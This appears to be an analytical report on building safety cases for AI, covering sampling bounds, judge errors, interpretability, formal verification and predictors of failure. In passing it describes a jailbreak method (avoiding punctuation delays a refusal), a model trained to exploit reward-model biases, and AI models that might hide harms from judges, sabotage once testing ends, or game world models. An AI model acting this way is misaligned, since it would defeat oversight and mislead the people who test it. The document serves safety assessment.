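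Tests built from real conversations contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Agents are harder to test this way because they act on files and networks, and developers cannot run an unreleased model on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate those systems' responses. At first, an AI judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator could consult the original code, past responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. A more capable judge, or the tested model itself, might still notice differences.

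### Errors by the judge

Nobody can read millions of answers, so developers usually have another AI model judge them. Suppose the judge flags a share s of the harmful answers and a share f of the harmless ones. If the true failure rate is R, the share of all answers that it flags is

F = sR + f(1 − R), so R = (F − f)/(s − f).

Developers can estimate s and f by having people check some of the judge's decisions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an equivalent correction for accuracy scores and widens the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates.

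The widening can be severe. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of AI models that accept speech, people checked a judge's decisions on 500 answers. The judge caught 183 of the 186 unsafe answers but also flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so s is about 98% and f about 14%. If this judge examined 10,000 safe answers, it would flag about 1,370 of them. The formula would give a failure rate of zero, but f comes from only 314 answers and could easily be a few percentage points too high. Allowing for that raises the upper 95% bound to about 4%, over 100 times the bound of 3 in 10,000 with a perfect judge.

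Developers can avoid most of this loss by having people review every flagged answer. If the reviewers correctly reject all 1,370 flags, the judge may still have missed a failure. It missed 3 of 186 failures in the check, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. Combining this uncertainty with the sampling uncertainty raises the bound from 3.0 to 3.9 in 10,000. If the judge missed half of all failures, the bound would be at least 6 in 10,000.

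These corrections assume that the judge is as accurate on the new answers as on those that people checked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this assumption can fail when developers reuse one model's error rates for another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 answers that people had labelled and found that judges did little better than chance on average in tests of resistance to attack. When a judge does little better than chance, s and f are nearly equal, so the formula divides by almost zero and the flags provide almost no information about R. A capable AI model might also hide a harmful action from the judge, which would make the true miss rate higher for the failures that matter most.

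### Where a sampled bound is enough

Despite these problems, AI developers have some advantages over materials engineers. Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so there is no variation between batches until the developer changes something. Tests are also cheap enough to run in large numbers. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, whereas the carbon-tape analysts had 18 coupons for their hot, wet strength value. Developers can check a prediction against real use within weeks, and outsiders can make rougher predictions from public data. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

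A sampled bound can therefore support a claim about failures that are fairly common, independent of one another and limited in harm. Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a day and can grant refunds of up to $50, a limit enforced by a separate program. If reviewers find no wrongful refunds in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, the shop can expect at most about 30 a day, costing at most about $1,500. It can recheck the rate every month, and a customer who finds a trick can steal only $50 per refund until someone notices.

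The same evidence is much weaker if the failures can happen together. Identical copies of a model share the same faults, so an unfamiliar error message in a new software release could lead thousands of agents to delete files on the same day. A sample from the month before would not contain that message. Backups and staff can cope with scattered failures more easily than simultaneous ones, so the shop's calculation would not apply even if the average rate over a year were still low.

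Sampling also cannot establish that a catastrophic failure will almost certainly never happen. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number of such failures is at most one in a hundred years, developers would need 300 years of failure-free use at the same volume. Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts might reduce the time required, but only if the same pattern continued far beyond the three orders of magnitude over which Jones and colleagues tested it. If an AI model waits until it is no longer being tested to commit sabotage, the sampled population may not include the prompts that trigger it.

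## Whether interpretability could explain and predict AI failures

An AI model that behaves well only until its tests end must already contain whatever will make it misbehave later. Sampling its answers may not reveal that cause, but its developers can examine its weights and activations. Interpretability research uses these to explain the model's behaviour. To support a safety case as a crack-growth calculation does, an explanation would have to identify a cause, a measurable driver, a rate, a threshold and a warning sign. Researchers can now identify the cause of some failures and detect others as they happen, but they have hardly any rates or thresholds.

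### How researchers look inside a network

The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula that reads one property from a network's activations. To build a probe for false statements, researchers run the AI model on a few thousand statements that people have labelled true or false, and record the activations at one layer, perhaps 4,000 numbers per statement. A standard fitting procedure finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for false statements and low for true ones. The researchers then test the probe on new statements. If it works, the activations contain information about truth, but the network may not use that information when it generates text.

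Researchers also use lenses, which translate a middle layer's activations into words. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a new version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

A probe finds only the property that researchers thought to label. To find others, they need units they can interpret one at a time. Neurons, the simple units that make up a layer, are often unsuitable because many of them respond to several things that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The usual explanation, called superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few patterns, called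 features, from a very large dictionary. They label each feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly.

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and ran it on one prompt at a time. Each active feature raises or lowers later ones by its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. If the activation is 4 and the strength is −0.5, the later feature falls by 2. The researchers discarded the small contributions and grouped features with similar meanings, which left a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the next word. The replacement doesn't match the original exactly, so the graphs also contain uninterpretable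 "error nodes" for the difference.

Researchers test whether a graph describes the original model by changing a feature's activation in that model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, Claude correctly gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph included features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated features for California instead, Claude answered Sacramento.

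### Tracing a false citation

Lindsey and colleagues used these tools to study an ordinary failure. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

The graphs suggest why. "Can't answer" features are active by default whenever a user asks Claude something, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. "Known entity" features respond to people and topics the model has learned about, and they suppress the "can't answer" features. This works well when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, because the model has also learned the answer. Karpathy's name activated several of the same "known entity" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. They suppressed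 the "can't answer" features even though the model could not recall a paper by Karpathy, and it produced a plausible guess.

The interventions support this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batson, Claude invented an answer, and the effect grew as they raised the activation. When they suppressed these features enough in the question about Karpathy, Claude declined to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already described features that detect whether a model recognises a name and affect whether it refuses.

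| Requirement | What the study found | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Features for a familiar name suppress the default refusal | Yes, for this prompt |
| Driver | The activation of those features | Yes |
| Rate | Higher activation had a stronger effect, but nobody fitted a curve | Direction only |
| Threshold | Enough suppression restored the refusal, but there is no general value | No |
| Warning sign | "Known entity" features are active when the model has no answer | Not tested |

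To find the rate and threshold, researchers could ask the model about hundreds of people, measure the activation before each answer, and plot how often the answer was false at each activation level. They would also need to distinguish correct answers from false ones, because the "known entity" features were more active for Michael Jordan, where the answer was right, than for Karpathy, where it was wrong. An alarm based on these features alone would often go off for correct answers.

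Even the explanation of the cause is incomplete. Most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the natural activations to have an interesting effect. Activating the "unknown name" features was apparently not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published cases from these successes.

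"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" analyzes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Claude began to give dangerous information but started to refuse at the beginning of its second sentence. An attribution graph, which maps how the model's internal features influence its output, linked the refusal to features that respond to a new sentence. The researchers reasoned that asking Claude to avoid punctuation would delay the refusal, and doing so did make the jailbreak somewhat more effective. They had used a mechanism to make a successful prediction, although for only one jailbreak.

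But when the researchers switched the "new sentence" features off, the result depended on attention, the part of the network that moves information from one word to another. Claude usually refused at once if they kept attention fixed, but went on complying if they let attention respond to the change. The graphs always treat attention as fixed, so they left out an important part of the mechanism. The calculation for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a similar gap, since it was accurate for the forces it included but left out others that mattered.

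### Forecasting failures on new inputs

An assessor would want an internal measurement to predict failures on inputs the researchers had not used, and to do so better than simpler methods. In 2025, Oscar Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was writing a long answer. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, the probe scored a random invented item higher than a random genuine one 90% of the time. The baseline, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ. It ranked the invented item higher 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

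These scores imply a useful but limited alarm. Suppose the scores for genuine and invented items are normally distributed with the same spread. If developers accept false alarms on 10% of genuine items, the probe catches about 70% of invented items and semantic entropy catches about 31%. If they accept false alarms on only 1%, the probe catches about 30%. The alarm comes while the model is writing, which may be early enough to stop an answer but doesn't give an assessor a failure rate before release.

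The study of harmful fine-tuning described earlier used activations to forecast failures further ahead, but it produced only a ranking and gave no failure rate for any prompt.

A detector that people can interpret may be less accurate than one they cannot. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual neurons to detect harmful text, based on what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a developer who only wants to block harmful text would usually choose a classifier. The neurons were also useful for finding hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

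Anthropic tested this kind of search in a blind exercise. One group trained a model to exploit known biases in the automatic scoring that developers use during training, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing this. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, did not. Because the exercise used only one model, it can't be used to estimate how often such teams would report a hidden objective in a model that has none.

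Lindsey and colleagues later found a feature in that model which represents these biases. It was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of 100 when they removed the dialogue format from the same text. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance of one odd habit, adding an unrequested verse to a poem, from about 48% to 12%. This is good evidence that the features help cause the habit. But because the first feature was active in every dialogue, it can't be used to predict which answers the biases will affect.

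Probes, like simulation codes, have a domain of validity. Hadas Orgad and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained to detect a model's errors on one set of questions often failed on others. In January 2026, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that existing probes for detecting misuse worked less well on inputs much longer than those in their training data. They proposed designs that worked better on long inputs, but an assessor would still need a list of the conditions in which each probe had been tested.

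### Proofs built from a mechanism

Researchers can also turn an explanation into a guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for tiny networks that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks have 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could also test every one.

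The networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and then copied what they attended to. If the input is 51, 50, 50 and 50, the largest number gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention. If it is 60 instead of 51, it gets almost all of it. This mechanism allowed the researchers to prove a minimum accuracy without testing each input separately. The results are averages over 151 networks:

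| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use a simplified description of those parts | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation leaves small effects unexplained, and a proof has to allow for these combining in the worst possible way. Suppose there are 100 such effects, each of which could raise or lower the score by 0.1. If their directions are random, they typically total about 1, but the worst case is 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost always be correct, but the proof cannot establish this. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of errors as a key obstacle.

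Sampling would give a tighter bound on these networks' error rate, though with less certainty. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about eight errors, which would bound the error rate at roughly 0.14% with 95% confidence. The proof of 95.3% accuracy allows an error rate of up to 4.7%, but it doesn't depend on a sample.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test of explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. The method has not scaled far. In 2024, follow-up work by Wilson Wu and colleagues applied it to small networks that had learned to combine 120 mathematical objects in pairs, a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times as fast as testing every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. A chatbot has far more possible inputs, and a harmful answer is much harder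 to define than the largest of four numbers.

### How much do researchers understand?

Some researchers argue that networks are easier to understand than the field has assumed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) explains that a neuron that responded to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts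 as one job.

Other work supports parts of the argument. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron contributes the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as learned features do. Researchers can therefore trace a mechanism through the network's own neurons, which avoids the mismatch between a model and its replacement.

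The most detailed evidence comes from Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another open model. Using a description, an AI judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This predicts neuron activity rather than failures, and the same accuracy would be less impressive for rare events. If a neuron were active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge were wrong about 5% of activating passages and 5% of the others, it would flag about 51 passages in every 1,000, of which only about one would activate the neuron.

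Critics doubt that these findings amount to understanding a whole model. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may be compatible, because researchers can know what each neuron does without knowing what the neurons do together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

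The number of neurons involved also grows with model size. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in their model raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 for each fragment of text. Explaining 97% of those 286,000 neurons would still leave about 8,600 unexplained for each fragment. The loss is also an average, so a 2.9% rise could hide a large change in rare behaviour.

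testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that researchers originally hoped interpretability would help them anticipate problems in new situations. An assessor needs this too. A description that someone wrote and checked on ordinary text may be accurate there and still omit what the neuron does on an unusual prompt.

Two leading teams have become less ambitious. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of bad behaviour. One reason is urgency, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better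 than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A safety case written now cannot rely on these teams to supply a full explanation soon, though the change does not show that one is impossible.

### Do networks share failure mechanisms?

A safety case may not need a full explanation. Engineers cannot track every atom in a wing, but they know that repeated loads extend cracks in metal parts, and they can measure how fast the cracks grow in small test samples. Interpretability could support a safety case in the same way if networks failed through a few mechanisms that stayed the same after retraining.

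Some mechanisms survive further training. Ferrando and colleagues found their name-recognition features in a model that had not yet been trained for chat, and the same features affected refusals in the chat version. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had learned earlier. But a fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so some similarity is unsurprising. Training again from new random weights is a harder test. The 151 networks that found the largest of four numbers were trained from different random weights and all used the same mechanism, but their task was very simple.

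For larger models, the list may be long. Hallucination, in which a model invents facts, probably covers several different failures. A model may recognize a name and wrongly treat the answer as known, as Claude did with Karpathy. It may also answer from memory when the user wanted it to rely on a document in the prompt, and *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) develops a probe to tell which source an answer came from. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, look for the causes of hallucination in the architecture. If they are right, models with the same architecture might share those causes. Jailbreaks seem less likely to have shared causes, because Lindsey and colleagues describe them as diverse, often specific to one model, and likely to use different mechanisms. Emergent misalignment can also depend on chance, since some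 models in the replication described earlier developed it in only one of two runs.

The similarities between separately trained networks described earlier may not help much to explain or predict failures. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes the hypothesis that large, diverse datasets lead networks to the same representations, while networks trained on smaller, less representative datasets each have their own flaws and blind spots. If so, networks may differ most in their failures, since failures are likely to be common where training data is sparse.

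An experiment could test whether there is a short, stable list:

1. Collect 1,000 failures of one kind, such as false citations, from a single model.
2. Trace each to a mechanism. Count the mechanism as the cause only if suppressing it prevents the failure and suppressing a random set of features of the same size does not.
3. Fit a curve from the driver to the failure rate, and set a threshold for the alarm.
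4. Train the model again from several random starting points, and with a different mix of data.
5. Predict which new prompts will make each retrained model fail, and how often, before running them.
6. Compare the predictions with those from cheaper methods, such as the previous model's failure rate or the model's own stated confidence.

Researchers could tell from the failures collected in the first step whether the list was short. A rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next failure will have a mechanism not yet on the list. The estimate is the number of mechanisms seen exactly once, divided by the number of failures. If 12 mechanisms appeared once among the 1,000 failures, the estimate is 1.2%. If 300 did, it is 30%, and a safety case that relied on the list would miss nearly a third of the failures. Researchers would have to count any failure they could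 not trace as a new mechanism, or the list would look more complete than it was. The estimate would apply only to prompts drawn in the same way, so attackers could still find mechanisms not on the list.

Retraining a frontier model several times would be very expensive. Developers could instead establish the list on small models, much as engineers measure crack growth on test coupons. Each new frontier model would then serve as a blind test, with developers publishing predicted failure rates before release and comparing them with the rates observed in use. If the curve from the small models predicted those rates for several releases in a row, an assessor would have reason to trust it for the next one.

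## Proving or predicting what a network will do

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or network meets a written specification. The proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried. A neural network with such a proof would have something like the checked code and domain of validity that engineers expect of a predictive model. Where no proof is possible, developers can try to predict which tasks an AI model will fail, or use it only in conditions like those it was tested in.

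### Bounding the output of two neurons

Suppose a tiny network receives a sensor reading x between −1 and 1. One neuron calculates a = max(0, x), another calculates b = max(0, −x), and the output is y = a + b. The specification requires that y never exceed 1.5. A tester could try a thousand readings and still not rule out a failure at an untested reading between two of them.

Bound propagation works with ranges instead of single readings. If x is between −1 and 1, then a and b are each between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because it allows a and b to be 1 at the same time, although a is 1 only when x = 1 and b is 1 only when x = −1.

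One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x is positive, b is zero and y is at most 1. If x is negative, a is zero and y is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the specification. But each neuron can double the number of cases, so splitting alone soon becomes impractical.

The other remedy is to bound each neuron with a sloping line. When x is between −1 and 1, a is never more than (x + 1)/2 and b is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

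y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, which proves the specification without any splitting. The best tools carry such lines through all the layers and split only where the result is too loose. If the specification had been that y never exceeds 0.9, a tool should have returned a counterexample, such as x = 1.

### From collision avoidance to image recognition

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied formal verification to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks of 300 neurons each to advise whether to turn, based on the speed and course of the aircraft and of an intruder. Earlier specialised tools could verify only networks with 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer. The paper proved, for example, that the system would always advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder was far enough away,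 and would never do so if the intruder was close and on a collision course.

Some of the original calculations took days, and others never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the prototype networks did not meet a quarter of the requirements.

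The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its two developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The winner's results on four of the benchmarks show the range of sizes:

| Network | Weights | What varies in the input | Settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
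| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Position, course and speed | 186 of 186 |
| Predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | Sensor readings | 62 of 62 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every brightness value, by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole picture | 18 of 18 |

A network's architecture, as well as its size, can make it hard to verify. The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many weights as VGG-16, but they use attention, as language models do, and attention is harder to bound. The benchmark also excludes the easiest cases, so the result of 123 out of 200 understates what the tool can do on these networks.

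Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then becomes less accurate. One of the competition's networks sorts small pictures into ten classes, and its developers trained it to withstand brightness changes of up to 8/255. It classifies 57% of unaltered pictures correctly, but a tool could prove that its answer would stay correct under such changes for only 35%.

The verification tools can be wrong. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers, and the established tool NeuralSAT gave 94. The winner gave one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples in the networks. Such benchmarks test a verifier much as manufactured solutions test a simulation code. Without them, a false proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Many of the algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its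 numbers. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check.

### What nobody can write as a formula

Some open language models have more than 200 billion weights, over 1,400 times as many as VGG-16. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that current verification methods apply only to small networks, but predicts that researchers will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of weights.

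Even with faster tools, researchers would still have to work out which property to prove. The specifications for ACAS Xu work because "close" means a distance in feet and "clear of conflict" is one of five outputs. A specification for a chatbot might be that no answer helps anyone hurt someone else, but nobody knows how to write that as a formula about text. A developer could define a harmful answer as one that a certain classifier flags, but a proof would then show only that the classifier never flags the chatbot's answers. The chatbot could still give any harmful answer that the classifier misses.

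One of the competition's benchmarks shows how much meaning is lost in the translation. Its designers took sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, and reworded each in several ways. They used a language model to convert every version into a list of numbers, which they reduced to 30 numbers. For each sentence, they drew the smallest box containing all its versions. The task was to prove or disprove that a small classifier puts every point in the box in the same class. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces, and a proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box.

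Such methods can still reveal weaknesses. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examined classifiers that screen prompts for language models. Without writing any attack prompts, it found regions where the classifiers would fail, even in those that had performed well in tests. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) attempts to set a rigorous bound on the probability that a language model produces a harmful response, which is closer to what an assessor needs. This also requires a definition of "harmful" that a computer can apply.

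### Cheap proofs for ordinary software

Formal verification of ordinary software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Nobody has to read them or trust Claude, because a computer checks each step. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) had argued that proofs suit language models for this reason. If the model invents a false step, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

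EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the guarantee. The guarantee covers 239 entry points to the libraries and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of their own internal checks.

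Almost every program should meet that specification, so the team did not need a new one for each library. But proving that a library does its job requires a specification of that job. A calendar library might never crash and still put Easter on the wrong date, and to rule that out, someone would have to write down the rules for Easter. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications, models and assumptions become the bottleneck. Their company sells verification services, but the independent consultant Hillel Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes a similar point, that one must have a property before one can verify it. Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aircraft accidents supports this view, since it attributes them to bad requirements instead of bad verification.

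Proofs that take little work can still strengthen an AI safety case, because much of the system around a network is ordinary software. Developers could prove that a guard program never passes a setting above a limit, or that a sandbox blocks every connection it is configured to block. The sandbox proof would not have prevented OpenAI's September incident if, as the company reported, the configuration was wrong.

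### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems around proofs from the start. Such a system has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. It also has a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. A reactor licence relies on similar parts: a simulation code, a limit of 2,200 °F and an uncertainty analysis.

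Suppose an AI model controls the flow of water into a tank that holds 100 cubic metres and now contains 80. In the world model, a pump removes between 0.9 and 1.1 cubic metres per minute. The specification is that the tank must not overflow in the next hour. If the AI proposes an inflow of u cubic metres per minute, the highest possible volume after an hour is

80 + 60(u − 0.9).

An inflow of 1.2 gives 98, so the verifier accepts it. An inflow of 1.3 gives 104, so the verifier rejects it.

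Like the guard program for a chemical plant, the verifier works without knowing how the AI chose its plan, even if the AI is trying to flood the building. Checking one proposed plan is also far easier than proving that a network will always propose good ones. Engineers can read and test the equations in a world model, which they cannot usefully do with billions of weights.

In 2024 Andrew Dickson objected that such a proof applies to the world model and not to the world. If debris slows the pump to 0.8 cubic metres per minute, an inflow of 1.2 brings the volume to 104 and the tank overflows. The proof is correct, but one of its assumptions is false. Engineers therefore have to validate the world model, with all the difficulties of validating a simulation code.

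A capable AI can make this harder by searching for plans that look good in the world model. Suppose 1,000 plans would all heat a vessel to the same temperature, and the model's predictions for them scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 °C. If the AI picks the plan with the lowest predicted temperature, that prediction will typically be about 32 °C too low. Validation on randomly chosen plans would not reveal an error of this size. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of world models learned from data, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish their safety.

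Dalrymple and colleagues give a partial answer. A world model need only cover the effects that matter to the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of caution. If the engineers assume that the pump might remove as little as 0.5 cubic metres per minute, the largest inflow the verifier will accept falls from 1.23 to 0.83. The tank is then safe despite the debris, but less useful.

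Engineers can also check the world model while the system runs. In the example, the volume should be at most 83 cubic metres after ten minutes. With the slow pump it would be 84, a sign that the model is wrong, and there would still be time to close the valve. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that AI agents could learn world models themselves, in a form that tools can analyse, and correct them when they detect a deviation.

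These replies are convincing for tanks, power grids and other physical systems that engineers already know how to model, but much weaker when the harm would come through people's actions. No validated equations exist for how a million users will act on a chatbot's advice, or for what a skilled attacker could do with partial instructions. A cautious model would need worst-case assumptions for both, and the verifier might then reject nearly every answer.

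### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to apply these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme initially led by Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

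ARIA has since changed the plan. It stopped the machine-learning part of the programme just before applications closed because, as Dalrymple explained in an interview with ARIA (2025), AI was improving so fast that many of the capabilities the programme needed would probably arrive without its help. Nora Ammann, the programme's present director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools that let AI agents produce proofs at scale. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It will end in late 2027.

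ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets include software for containing AI agents. The work is useful, but most of it concerns ordinary programs, for which proofs are already becoming easier to produce. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become more common, trust will depend on specifications and assumptions that people have to audit, and the programme also funds research on how to do this.

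### Predicting success from demands and abilities

An engineer predicts whether a rod will hold by comparing the stress in it with its strength. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try a similar comparison between the demands of a task and the abilities of an AI model. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding of other minds, each running from 0 to "5 or above". A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. The researchers then measured how often each of 15 AI models succeeded at each level of demand, and summarised the results as a profile of each model's abilities.

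In their simplified example, an AI model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. An average score doesn't allow such a prediction. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics test, but that figure does not show which questions it would get wrong.

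To make more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a program, called an assessor, on the ratings and results. It predicted success better than programs that worked directly from the questions' text, especially on tasks and benchmarks outside its training data.

Deciding how far to trust such a predictor is much like deciding how far to trust a simulation code. Holding out whole benchmarks is a better test than holding out random questions, because random questions usually resemble those in the training data. A blind prediction for a new AI model would be an even stricter test.

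The predicted probabilities also have to match the observed frequencies. If a predictor gives 1,000 tasks a 90% chance of success and the model completes 900, the predictor is well calibrated at that level. If the model completes only 700, the calibration error is 20 percentage points. Good calibration is not enough, because a predictor that gave every task the average success rate would be well calibrated but useless for choosing between tasks. Calibration is hard to check where safety requires near certainty. By the 3/n rule, a developer who wants to rely on predictions of 99% success needs about 300 such tasks without a failure.

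The scales could also help to define a domain of validity. An assessor could compare the highest demand tested on each scale with the demands of the proposed use, as the engineers could have done with the volume of foam in the Columbia analysis. However, all demands of 5 or more share one category, so a task far harder than any tested could get the same rating as one just within the tested range. The tests also leave most combinations of demands untested, because six levels on each of 18 scales give about 10¹⁴ combinations and the researchers had 16,108 questions.

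An AI model measures the demands. Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against people's. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the scales to pick smaller sets of test questions, relied on GPT-4o for the ratings. Such ratings may be least reliable for the hardest tasks, which may be beyond the rating model's abilities.

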